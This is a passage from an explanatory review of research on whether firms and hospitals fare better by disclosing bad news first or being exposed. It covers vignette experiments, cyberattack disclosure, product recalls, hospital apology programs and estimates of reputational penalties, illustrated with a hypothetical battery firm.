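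Since nobody has an opinion of Megalane, readers can judge it only from the text. This probably exaggerates the effect of whatever the researcher varies, because people's earlier opinions of a real firm would also affect their reactions. Kim (2014), in *The Role of Prior Expectancies and Relational Satisfaction in Crisis*, studied how 207 students saw BP about a year after the company had contained the leak that caused its 2010 oil spill. All of them lived in an affected state and had bought BP's products. Those who remembered being satisfied with BP before the spill still thought better of it than the others did. Remembered satisfaction predicted their view of BP's reputation more strongly than their bad feelings about the spill did (standardized coefficients of 0.56 and −0.37). The 0.56 is probably too high, since people's memory of having liked a company may depend on what they think of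 it now.

People also have no earlier expectations of an invented firm, so it can't disappoint them. Students who had expected BP to protect the environment felt worse about the spill. A vignette may therefore understate the damage to a real battery firm that has spent years advertising its safety.

In the second part of Kim's study, 149 students rated BP, attended an hour-long lecture, read one of four messages adapted from BP's own statements (or no message) and rated it again. A message about the cleanup and BP's $20 billion pledge for recovery raised its reputation by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings didn't change in the group that read no message. It seems a real firm can still improve its reputation a year after a real disaster. But a message about a scholarship program raised it by 0.49 points, so the students may partly have been reacting to reading something nice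 about BP. Everyone already knew about the spill, so the study can't show whether it matters who breaks the news. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen's Pepsi experiment tested that with a real company but an invented crisis, and found the usual benefit of confessing.

Every participant in a vignette experiment also reads about the risk, but many of the battery firm's customers would never see its announcement or the newspaper's report. Experiments therefore overstate the average effect on all customers, though perhaps not the effect on those who hear the news.

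Page's participants read a single account that nobody disputed. In real scandals, critics respond and may call a confession a tactic. Confessing lost its advantage with mock jurors when they were told this, so experiments without rival voices probably make confession look better than it is. But a single account also leaves out the weeks of coverage that may follow an exposure. Public figures who confess seem to get fewer articles than those exposed by others, so in this respect experiments may understate the advantage of confessing.

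Immediate ratings probably overstate lasting damage, since most reactions fade. The evidence is thin because researchers rarely question participants a second time, and even Kim waited only an hour to do so. Blame can clearly last, though. A year after BP contained the leak, Kim's students still rated the company's blame at about 5.8 out of 7. Nobody had asked them in 2010, so we don't know how much higher their ratings had been.

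Finally, people can condemn a company in a questionnaire without spending anything, while a cyclist who gives up on a battery has to buy another one. The best evidence on this difference comes from elections. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined experiments that told people about politicians' corruption. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points of support in survey experiments but none in field experiments, which informed real voters before real elections. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) also found no overall effect on voting in six field experiments, although the two reviews probably share some trials.

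The reaction of a voter who really did learn of the scandal probably lies somewhere between Incerti's two figures. The survey figure may be too large, since Incerti suggests that people in surveys give the respectable answer and don't have to face the downsides of acting on it. Some of the field campaigns may have been weak or failed to reach the intended voters, which would make the field figure too small.

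People who rate a firm that hid a fire risk know which answer sounds respectable, so vignettes probably overstate how many customers would leave. Some of the reaction remains when acting on it costs real money. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, students refused to pass money to a partner who had lied to them, even in rounds when passing it would have earned them $3, though that is a small amount compared with the cost of replacing a battery.

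### Survey answers compared with real votes

Some Swiss towns used to hold referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant and then voted in secret. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, tested survey experiments against these votes. In 2014, more than ten years after the referendums ended, they asked 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same towns to judge invented applicants. The descriptions covered the same seven characteristics as the leaflets, including age, education and country of origin.

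In the real votes, applicants' country of origin mattered most. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and age and sex made almost no difference. Hainmueller and colleagues estimated 21 such effects and compared each with the same effect in the surveys. The table shows the gaps between the survey and vote estimates in percentage points. The last column shows how closely each survey's predicted rejection rates for the real applicants matched the rates predicted from the votes.

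| Survey design | Average gap | Largest gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, judged separately | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Students and university staff: two in a table, choose one | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

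Hainmueller and colleagues' conclusion that the surveys of citizens did remarkably well holds for the best design, which almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. But a typical crisis vignette is more like the single-paragraph design, which found no reliable effect of origin. That design's average gap of 4 points from the real results is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 21 real effects were close to zero. By a rough count, a survey that found no effects would have done about as well.

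The likely reason is that people weren't paying much attention. Of those who read single paragraphs, 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw two applicants in a table and judged them separately. People who give the same answer every time pull all the estimated effects toward zero. A dull vignette can therefore understate an effect, as may have happened with Kotowski's students and their 25-page packet.

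The student sample matched the real votes far less closely than the citizens who answered the same kind of questions. Fourteen of its 21 effects differed significantly from those in the real votes, compared with six for the citizens. The students showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, but penalized Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8. They may have unusual views on immigration, and people's reactions to a lie might vary less from group to group. Still, the students missed a large effect and showed others that the voters didn't, so we can't assume that student samples always err in one direction.

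The Swiss comparison suggests that a survey can show which facts matter more than others, provided that the right people take part and pay attention. But surveys are a poor guide to how many people will act. The best design predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, and they rejected 37%. The Swiss surveys made people look more lenient than they were, whereas those in Incerti's review made voters look harsher. Respondents may have given the answers that sounded respectable, which meant being tolerant of immigrants and intolerant of corruption.

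Hainmueller and colleagues consider this a hard test because of the ten-year gap and the sensitive subject. But it was easy in one way, because the real vote was much like a vignette. A Swiss voter read a few facts about a stranger and voted yes or no, usually with little personally at stake. A firm's customers, by contrast, hear about a scandal over weeks from sources that contradict each other, and they may depend on the product.

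### Small samples and selective publication

Kim tried to limit each group to 30 students to reduce the risk of a false positive, which is finding an effect that doesn't exist. But that risk depends on the significance threshold, usually 5%, and not on the number of participants. Small groups make real effects easier to miss.

If confessing improves trustworthiness by r = 0.13, the pooled estimate from Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, an experiment with 30 people per group has only about a one in six chance of finding a significant benefit. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 230 people per group. If the true effect is closer to r = 0.25, as the raw ratings in their main experiment suggest, the smaller experiment would still miss it about half the time.

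Small experiments that find a significant effect will tend to overestimate it. With 30 people per group, a difference is significant only if it reaches about half a standard deviation, which is twice the true effect if r is 0.13. If journals mainly publish significant results, the average published effect will be too large.

Crisis experiments also tend to measure several outcomes, such as trust, blame, anger and buying intentions. With five unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one will look significant is 23%. The risk is lower when the outcomes are related, as they usually are in these experiments, but it doesn't disappear. A message can also affect outcomes differently. In Kim's experiment, a message that played down the spill reduced blame the most but left BP's reputation unchanged, while the message about the cleanup and the $20 billion improved BP's reputation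 but barely affected blame. If a researcher reported only one of these outcomes, the choice of outcome could determine which message they recommended.

Small differences in wording matter too. *Crisis response strategy manipulation*, a systematic review with three experiments, found that an explicit apology worked better than an implicit one, and better still when the company also took corrective action. Two studies of "apology" may therefore have tested different things. Ma and Zhan found that even the link between blame and reputation varied with the scenario researchers chose.

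Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues included experiments with unclear results in their pooled analysis, which gives a rare chance to see how selective publication can distort findings. Confessing increased perceived trustworthiness by about the same amount in the main experiment as in the pooled analysis. But the extra credibility from explaining the reason for confessing fell from r = 0.12 in the main experiment to 0.04 overall, and a similar gain in perceived expertise disappeared. Publishing only the main experiment would have exaggerated a very small effect on credibility and given evidence for an effect on expertise that may not exist.

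Ma and Zhan's averages come from published studies, so they may be too high for the same reason. Page points out that the field has few replications. Preregistration would help, because researchers who publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data can't quietly choose the most favorable result afterwards. Petersen and colleagues preregistered their vaccine experiments. Dunning and colleagues coordinated six trials and registered the combined analysis in advance. Research on confession and exposure seems to have no project of that size.

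### The missing comparison

An experiment in which every participant hears about the fault can't show whether the battery firm should disclose it, even if the experiment is large, preregistered and run on real customers. Many experiments on confession, including the one in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, have this limitation.

In the earlier example, customers rated their trust at 7 if they never heard of the test, 5 if the firm told them and 4 if a newspaper did. If p is the chance of exposure, silence gives an average rating of 7(1 − p) + 4p, while confession gives 5. Confession gives the higher rating only if p is above two-thirds. Suppose instead that customers who never heard of the test would have rated the firm only 5.5. Confession would still score one point higher than exposure, so the usual experiment would give the same result, but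 confession would now be the better choice whenever p is above one-third.

A third group that never hears the bad news, like the one in Williams and colleagues' mock trial, would provide the missing rating. It wouldn't provide an estimate of p, because the researcher decides whose secret comes out in an experiment, while for a real firm that depends on leaks, inspections and accidents.

Vignette experiments are most reliable about the direction of an effect. Studies with quite different scenarios mostly find that people trust a source more when it confesses than when somebody else exposes it, and few of their biases would reverse that result. Random assignment also makes the experiments useful for finding the conditions under which confession works. They are weaker evidence of why it works, because researchers usually measure credibility in the same questionnaire as everything else, and people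 who like the speaker for some other reason may give higher ratings throughout.

Ratings also can't show how much money a firm would lose. No experiment described so far links a point on a trust scale to a specific number of lost sales, and Incerti's review suggests that the losses could be much smaller than the ratings imply. A single session also can't show whether customers will still be angry when they next need a battery.

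## Firms and hospitals that disclosed first

Field studies can measure the real losses and lawsuits that vignette experiments miss. But they have a selection problem, because organizations choose whether to disclose first, and those that do may have smaller problems or better managers than those that wait.

### Cyberattacks that companies announced or hid

A company that learns it has been hacked before outsiders do can choose whether to announce the attack. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 US public companies between 2010 and 2015. The companies announced 143 of them before outsiders found out, or at the same time. They withheld another 47, meaning they knew about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider discovered it. The companies treated the remaining 86 as too small to matter.

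The table compares the first two groups. Share-price changes are relative to the market as a whole.

| | Disclosed | Withheld, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Share price after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity of the attack (0 to 10) | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's own damage estimate, as a share of its market value (32 attacks) | 0.62% | 1.81% |
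| Stock analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| Serious weaknesses in financial controls, previous five years | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The losses after disclosed attacks were too small to distinguish from zero. For a firm worth $2 billion, the gap between the two groups after 30 trading days would be about $57 million. The measured losses don't seem to leave out an earlier drop caused by rumors, because the share prices of companies in the sample had risen slightly in the days before the news.

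But the withheld attacks were probably worse, so they would have cost more even if the companies had announced them. The companies that hid attacks also had weaker controls, which might make investors react more strongly to any bad news.

Amir and colleagues tried to remove these differences by holding constant the severity of the attack and several characteristics of the company, but the gap after 30 trading days shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points. However, their severity index is crude because it relies on facts such as the type of data and the number of records stolen, which can't capture everything investors worry about.

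Their other method used differences in state law. Companies incorporated in states with strict notification rules withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere, and a company's state of incorporation shouldn't affect how bad an attack is. The estimates based on this difference are too unstable to support their conclusion that withholding by itself does not hurt the share price. Taken literally, the estimates imply that hiding an attack raises the share price by 20% after three trading days and lowers it by 12% after 30. Only about six of the withheld attacks hit companies in the strict states, so there was little to compare. Hiding an attack probably does carry some penalty of its own, but its size is very uncertain.

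The 47 withheld attacks also include only those that later became public. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those six years, while investigators counted more than 20,000 data breaches across American private business. Many of those breaches hit companies without publicly traded shares, but some public companies surely kept attacks secret and lost nothing on the stock market.

Amir and colleagues also estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In the model they use, investors who hear nothing mark a share down by the chance that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage from a hidden attack. Managers disclose only if the attack would cost less than that markdown. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and this limit, the limit is twice the average:

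chance of a hidden attack = (2 × 0.72%) ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only if investors already see at least a 40% chance that they are hiding one. Using the companies' own damage figures raises this threshold to 69%, and the model assumes that nobody discovers a hidden attack. The exact threshold is therefore unreliable, but it makes sense that managers disclose more when silence already looks suspicious.

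### When an early recall alarms investors

Customers must be told about a recall however it starts, so recall studies compare firms that act early with firms that wait. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) studied recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. Share prices fell further after proactive recalls than after passive ones, whatever the type of firm or product.

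Chen and colleagues suggest that investors take quick action as a sign that the firm expects heavy losses. If the battery firm recalls every pack before any customer complains, investors may worry about what its laboratory found. The mock jurors in Dolnik and colleagues' experiments drew the opposite conclusion, that a volunteered fact must be less damaging than it sounds. A recall could therefore increase customers' trust in the firm while lowering its share price.

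Investors may also have been right about the faults. If firms act fastest when a product is most dangerous, proactive recalls will look costly even if acting early saves money. Among the cyberattacks, by contrast, companies were more likely to hide the serious ones. One possible reason is that the theft of a database may never be discovered, whereas a more dangerous product is harder to hide because it can go on injuring people until somebody notices.

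The short-term reaction may also differ from the long-term one. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) analyzed 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015 and tracked both the immediate reaction and portfolios of the carmakers' shares over longer periods. According to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, voluntary recalls and efforts to put things right afterwards were best for a company's long-term value. But carmakers that volunteer may be better run, and many other things affect share prices over long periods.

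Results elsewhere are mixed. Investors in China reacted worse to passive recalls than to proactive ones, but across 296 recalls in several industries, there was no reliable difference between the two. Together, these studies don't show that an early recall reliably protects the share price.

Managers may also suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and hurting their job prospects, according to an argument cited in a review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024). A recall that benefits the firm in the long run could still hurt the career of the manager who orders it.

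### Hospitals that admit errors

In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its investigation of a claim found a medical error. If it found none, it explained its conclusion and defended itself. By February 2003 it was also using reports from staff and others to find injuries that patients hadn't complained about. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before the program with the years 2003 to 2007, when it was fully running.

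| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and discharges, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and discharges, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of revenue, monthly average | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Half of all claims had taken more than 1.36 years to resolve before the program began. Afterwards, half took less than 0.95 years.

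Unlike most experiments on confession, the Michigan comparison includes errors that could have stayed hidden. Under the old approach, some patients never learned of an error, so it cost the hospital nothing. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* cites an official estimate that only about 4% of people harmed by healthcare in England make a claim. A hospital that tells the other 96% might therefore expect many more claims. Michigan got fewer, although its records don't show which claims began with a disclosure or how many errors patients still never heard about.

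The study had no comparison hospital, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years. A 1994 state limit on some malpractice damages may have contributed. Still, the health system's rate of claims was steady until the program began and fell afterwards. Its total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% lower than its actuaries had predicted from earlier experience and outside trends.

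Disclosure was only one part of the program. The hospital also connected its investigations to efforts to prevent injuries, and the number of incidents reported internally rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. If staff used those reports to make care safer, fewer patients would have had injuries to sue over. The program also included offers of money, so the results may not apply to a hospital that admits an error and pays nothing.

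The share of closed claims that led to compensation fell from about 50% to 43%. Perhaps patients were more willing to believe the hospital when it denied an error. But Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital may not have disclosed every error, and some of the savings could have come at patients' expense.

Later studies cover other kinds of hospitals. At Erlanger Health System's five hospitals in Tennessee, doctors are not employees and buy their own insurance, unlike doctors at Michigan. *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that legal claims fell by 66% and defense costs by 51% after Erlanger started a disclosure program in 2009. When staff explained an error to patients and their families, 43% of cases ended with an apology alone, even though 60% of those patients had lawyers.

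*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, by Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, is the most useful later study. It compares four Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals that had no program. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. These results are much weaker than those from Michigan and Tennessee, which suggests that some of the gains there would have happened anyway.

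Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits* describes 989 cases of harm at two Massachusetts hospital systems with programs for explaining what happened and apologizing. Only 5% led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. When the programs paid compensation, the median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 nationally for patients who won malpractice lawsuits. But patients who win lawsuits probably have more serious injuries, so the difference doesn't show how much the hospitals saved.

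These results are good evidence that admitting errors and offering compensation won't raise hospitals' costs. The evidence that it lowers them is weaker, partly because hospitals that volunteer may already be better at handling complaints. The studies also measure claims and costs rather than trust, and a patient can accept a payment without trusting the hospital again. A medical error usually harms one patient, but if the battery firm announced an overheating problem, thousands of customers could file claims at once.

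### Lighter penalties for self-reporting

Governments can make disclosure more attractive by reducing penalties for firms that report themselves. Under a policy that the US Justice Department's Criminal Division issued in May 2025, a company avoids prosecution if it voluntarily reports a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. It must report promptly, before there is an imminent threat of exposure, and it must still give up its profits from the crime. A company that acts in good faith but narrowly misses these conditions can get 75% off the low end of the usual range of fines.

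If an employee reports misconduct both to the company and to the government, the company can still qualify under the policy by reporting it within 120 days of hearing from the employee. This gives managers a reason to act quickly on an internal warning, since the government may have received it too.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for facilities that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Immunity from prosecution also made self-reporting more likely. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that reported themselves. Those that also committed to policing themselves later complied better with the law.

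Leniency therefore seems to work best alongside a real threat of inspection. But facilities that report themselves may have less to hide or may already be planning to improve, and researchers can't compare them with facilities whose violations nobody found. A lighter fine also doesn't stop customers from suing.

### Why organizations rarely go first

Nobody knows how often organizations disclose bad news first. In Amir and colleagues' sample, companies announced three-quarters of the serious attacks that became public, but the figure would be lower if it included the attacks that stayed secret.

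Studies of what organizations say in a crisis suggest that candor is unusual. *Reputation Repair at the Expense of Providing Instructing and Adjusting Information* (Kim, Avery and Lariscy, 2011) reviewed 51 articles on crises, published between 1991 and 2009. Denial appeared in 57% of them and a full apology in 19%. The main goal of the response was to repair the organization's image in about 80%, to protect public safety in one case, and to protect public health in one.

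These figures count kinds of response, so an organization that broke the news itself could still be counted under denial. Researchers also tend to write about crises that went badly, and 12 of the 51 articles reported experiments, where the researchers may have invented the response. The count is therefore only indirect evidence of how rarely organizations disclose a problem first.

Interviews with 25 Belgian crisis communicators, reported in *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice*, help explain why organizations wait to disclose bad news. All 25 accepted in theory that an organization should disclose bad news before anyone else does. In practice, many preferred to solve the problem internally and hope that it did not become public. One consultant advised preparing a statement, watching the press and releasing it only if the story appeared. Another practitioner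 would speak first only if the news was certain to get out.

Consultants also had trouble persuading managers to disclose early. Managers would agree that it had worked for other companies but say that their own situation was different. If managers mostly disclose when exposure seems likely, they may miss the extra credit that job applicants in Krylova and colleagues' study earned for confessing when discovery was unlikely.

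About half of the 13 outside consultants said they often clashed with their clients' lawyers. In-house communication managers saw more value in legal advice and usually looked for a compromise. One consultant said the lawyers usually warn that opponents will use a statement in court two years later. A firm that accepts responsibility in the first hours may also weaken its legal position, even if it later turns out not to have caused the problem.

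Silence can also prevent a lawsuit altogether if nobody discovers the problem. Amir and colleagues note that litigation follows almost every data breach that becomes public, whether the company or an outsider disclosed it, so a company that discloses can expect to be sued. Lawyers also have less reason to weigh the benefits of candor, because they are responsible for the lawsuit and usually not for the customers a firm might lose.

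The same fear has held hospitals back. Hospitals in a New York program funded by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, had some success with disclosing errors but more trouble with apologies and compensation. They said this was partly because New York law doesn't stop patients from using an apology as evidence in a lawsuit. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) reports that support for disclosure programs is widespread in healthcare but that few organizations run them reliably. American hospitals must now tell Medicare and Medicaid, the government insurance programs, whether they have a disclosure program.

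## What firms lose when concealment is exposed

When a newspaper exposes a hidden danger, only part of the fall in the firm's share price comes from lost trust. Financial economists call that part the reputational penalty, and they estimate it by subtracting the rest:

reputational penalty = total abnormal loss − fines and legal costs − correction of inflated value

Suppose the battery firm's abnormal loss is $100 million, as in the earlier example. Investors expect the firm to pay $15 million in fines and settlements and $40 million for a recall. The recall counts as a correction of inflated value, because the packs were faulty all along and the firm would have been worth $40 million less if investors had known. The remaining $45 million is the reputational penalty.

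### The cost of false accounts

The best-known estimate comes from Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*. They studied the 585 firms that US federal authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002, and had enough data to estimate the penalty for 384 of them. For each of the 384, they added up the abnormal losses on every day that brought news of the case, from the first sign of trouble to the final ruling. On average, these firms lost 38% of their value.

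The estimate of how much false accounts inflated a firm's value is the largest amount the firm wrote off in any one year of the case, multiplied by its industry's usual ratio of market value to book value. Suppose a firm with assets of $100 million reports $110 million, and investors in its industry pay $1.50 for each dollar of assets. The false report raises the firm's value from $150 million to $165 million. When the truth comes out, the firm should lose $15 million even if its reputation is unharmed.

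The table shows the results for all 384 firms and for the 194 that survived as independent companies.

| | All firms, total | All firms, per $1 of false value | Survivors, per $1 of false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of inflated value | $37.4 billion | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Fines and investors' lawsuits | $13.6 billion | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| Remainder, attributed to reputation | $101.5 billion | $2.71 | $3.83 |
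| Total loss | $152.5 billion | $4.08 | $5.25 |

For each dollar of falsely inflated value, a firm lost that dollar and another $3.08, mostly through damage to its reputation. The largest firms account for most of the total losses. The average loss was $397 million, but half the firms lost less than about $21 million.

Firms that broke the news themselves did no better with investors. In more than half of the cases with a known first sign of trouble, the firm announced the accounting irregularities itself. Shares fell by an average of about 26% on the day of such an announcement, compared with 25% for all first signs of trouble. These losses suggest that a firm that has already deceived its investors can't protect its share price much by speaking first. They are a poor guide to what would happen to a battery firm that announced its test result before misleading anyone, because these firms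 had already misled investors and some may have known that exposure was close.

### Errors in the subtracted items

The reputational penalty is what remains after subtracting the other items, so an error in any of them makes the penalty wrong by the same amount. If investors expect the battery recall to cost $60 million rather than $40 million, the firm's penalty is $25 million rather than $45 million.

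Karpoff and colleagues tested their result by assuming market-to-book ratios 50% higher than the usual ones. The reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties, but by their totals it would fall from $2.71 to about $1.48 for each dollar of false value. The usual ratios could plausibly be too low, because a firm that fakes rapid growth may persuade investors to pay more for each dollar of its assets. Exposure would then lower the ratio as well as the assets.

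They also treated missing data on write-offs as zero, which makes the correction too small and the estimated penalty too large for some firms. But they counted write-offs that had nothing to do with the fraud and couldn't measure losses after a firm had left the stock exchange, both of which make the estimate too small. They consider their estimate conservative. The penalty was probably large whichever choices one prefers, but the exact figure of $2.71 is much less certain.

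Legal costs cause a similar problem. The calculation subtracts the fines and settlements courts and regulators eventually imposed, while the share price reflects what investors expected when they heard the news. If investors expected larger fines than the firm received, the calculation counts the difference as lost reputation. The remainder also includes costs that have little to do with trust, such as managers' time spent on an investigation and new financial controls.

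These errors partly cancel out across hundreds of firms, but they can be serious for a single firm. For 78 of the 384 firms, the subtraction left a reputational loss of zero or less, as if exposure had not hurt their reputations or had even helped them.

### When the victims are outsiders

Pollution cases give a very different result. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost about as much value as their legal penalties would predict. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, which has the same title, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and found no significant reputational penalty in newer cases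 either.

The usual explanation is that only people who trade with a firm can impose a reputational penalty on it. A customer who learns that the firm cheats its customers can buy elsewhere. A lender can charge more interest, and a supplier can ask for payment in advance. People who live downstream from the firm's factory may be angrier, but they have no business to withdraw. Unless they can persuade customers or regulators to act, the firm loses only what a court awards them.

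Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested this explanation on British cases from 2001 to 2011. British regulators at the time usually said nothing until they had finished an investigation and decided the penalty. Because investors learned of the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day, and private lawsuits rarely followed, there is much less guesswork about legal costs. The study started with 83 announcements about listed companies and kept 40, after dropping those that had leaked, left the amount of compensation undecided or coincided with other important news about the firm.

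In 26 of these cases, the misconduct harmed the firm's own customers or investors, for example through misleading advertisements or unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it harmed outsiders, for example through weak checks on money laundering. The table gives the averages over the three days around the announcement, as a percentage of the firm's value.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
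|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None |

Firms that harmed outsiders received larger fines on average, yet their shares didn't fall. Across all 40 cases, the reputational penalty was about nine times the fine, and about five times the fine and compensation combined. For a battery firm worth $2 billion, a penalty of 2.31% would be about $46 million.

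With only 14 cases of harm to outsiders, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a moderate penalty may have gone unnoticed. The gap between the two groups also shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points once Armour and colleagues accounted for the firm's size and industry, the size of the payment and whether the case came after the 2007 financial crisis. But the gap remained statistically significant, and it fits the American evidence on pollution. A VoxEU column on the study argues that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, because the market won't penalise firms in those cases.

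Many cases don't fit neatly into either group. A battery fire in an apartment building harms neighbors who never bought anything from the firm, but customers who read about it will worry about their own batteries. Volkswagen's emissions cheating polluted everyone's air and also deceived the people who bought the cars. If the battery firm had dumped chemicals in a river, its customers might disapprove but keep buying. The size of the penalty seems to depend on whether the firm's trading partners think they could be harmed next.

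That would also explain why a firm that deceives its investors can lose customers, who might reasonably wonder whether it will still be there to honor a warranty. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) summarizes a study in which firms that had committed fraud sold less afterwards and spent more on selling. The losses were much larger than the fines.

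### Why similar cases cost different amounts

Investors rarely see the internal evidence when misconduct comes to light, and firms under suspicion have good reason to release as little of it as they can. *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) therefore examines how the press first reported 345 acts of misconduct in five European countries between 1995 and 2005. The acts included fraud, bribery, price-fixing, discrimination and pollution.

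Share prices fell further when the first reports gave clear, credible information that the misconduct had happened, that the firm was responsible and that deeper organizational problems had caused it. When the press blamed the company rather than particular individuals, signs that the company could fix the problem reduced the fall. Carberry and colleagues reason that investors agree on what a clear report means and sell together, but interpret an ambiguous one differently.

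A rumor that some of the battery firm's packs run hot would leave investors unsure what happened and who was responsible. A leaked laboratory report, with a date and a list of the managers who received it, would remove most of that doubt and suggest that the problem went beyond one bad batch. This agrees with the experiments on blame. But serious misconduct probably also leaves clearer evidence, so investors may have been reacting partly to the misconduct itself, not only to how the press described it.

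A company's share price doesn't always fall sharply when it emerges that managers knew about a deadly fault. Carberry and colleagues point out that General Motors' shares lost only 1.8% in the week after an April 2014 lawsuit over faulty ignition switches, which were linked to 124 deaths and which executives had known about for more than a decade. However, GM had begun recalling the cars two months earlier, so investors already knew much of the story and that week's fall doesn't reflect the full cost of the scandal.

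Losses also vary with the kind of firm. In the British cases, large firms lost a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. In the American accounting cases, reputation made up more of the loss at firms that did research and development or had few physical assets, though the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak. Customers and partners of such firms have to rely more on trust, because it is hard to write a contract that covers everything they care about.

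Mays Business School's *Understanding the Real Impact of Securities Litigation on Corporate Reputation* (2025) describes research concluding that misconduct damages a firm's reputation but the litigation process itself does not. Staying silent on lawyers' advice may save a firm the cost of a lawsuit, but this evidence suggests it doesn't protect the firm's reputation if the misconduct comes out.

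### Smaller estimates from more countries

A broader review suggests the typical loss is much smaller than 38%. *Financial crime and punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2024) combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crimes in 17 countries. Share prices fell by an average of 4.8% in the days around the news, or an estimated 2.1% after correcting for selective publication. These are total losses, including fines, so the reputational penalty must be smaller.

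The two figures measure different things. Karpoff and colleagues added up the losses from every announcement in cases that lasted more than four years on average, while the studies in the review usually cover a few days around one announcement. The review also includes many lesser offenses, such as insider trading. De Batz and Kočenda found that share prices fell further for accounting fraud, for crimes in the United States and other common-law countries, and after allegations, all of which apply to the American accounting cases.

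A fall of 38% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a firm that US authorities pursue for serious accounting fraud, and about 2% for a firm whose ordinary financial crime is revealed by a single piece of news. Neither figure closely fits a firm that hid a physical danger. The battery firm would have deceived its customers about their safety, which should cost it more than an ordinary breach of financial rules. But its accounts could still be accurate apart from the cost of the recall, so investors would have less reason to doubt its other statements than they would after accounting fraud.

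### How long the losses last

Most event studies cover only a few days, so they can't show whether the damage lasts. In the British cases where customers or investors were the victims, share prices had not recovered ten days after the announcement. Many of the American firms never recovered, since about half of the 384 failed or left the stock exchange while their cases were still open. Some may have falsified their accounts because they were already failing. But reputation accounted for an even larger share of the loss among the firms that survived, so the failing firms don't explain the overall result.

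Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, followed firms for longer. They studied data breaches and 2,700 other events that damaged firms' reputations, mostly bad news about their social or environmental conduct. The firms' share prices fell by only 1% to 1.5% at first, but their market-to-book ratios remained lower for up to five years. Investors may have underestimated the damage when the news broke, in which case ordinary event studies understate it too. But the ratio also falls when a firm adds to its assets, so it doesn't measure only lost confidence.

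Outside criminals often cause data breaches, and most of these firms may have hidden nothing. Deliberate concealment would probably do more lasting harm, but the study doesn't test that.

Evidence on particular groups is thinner:

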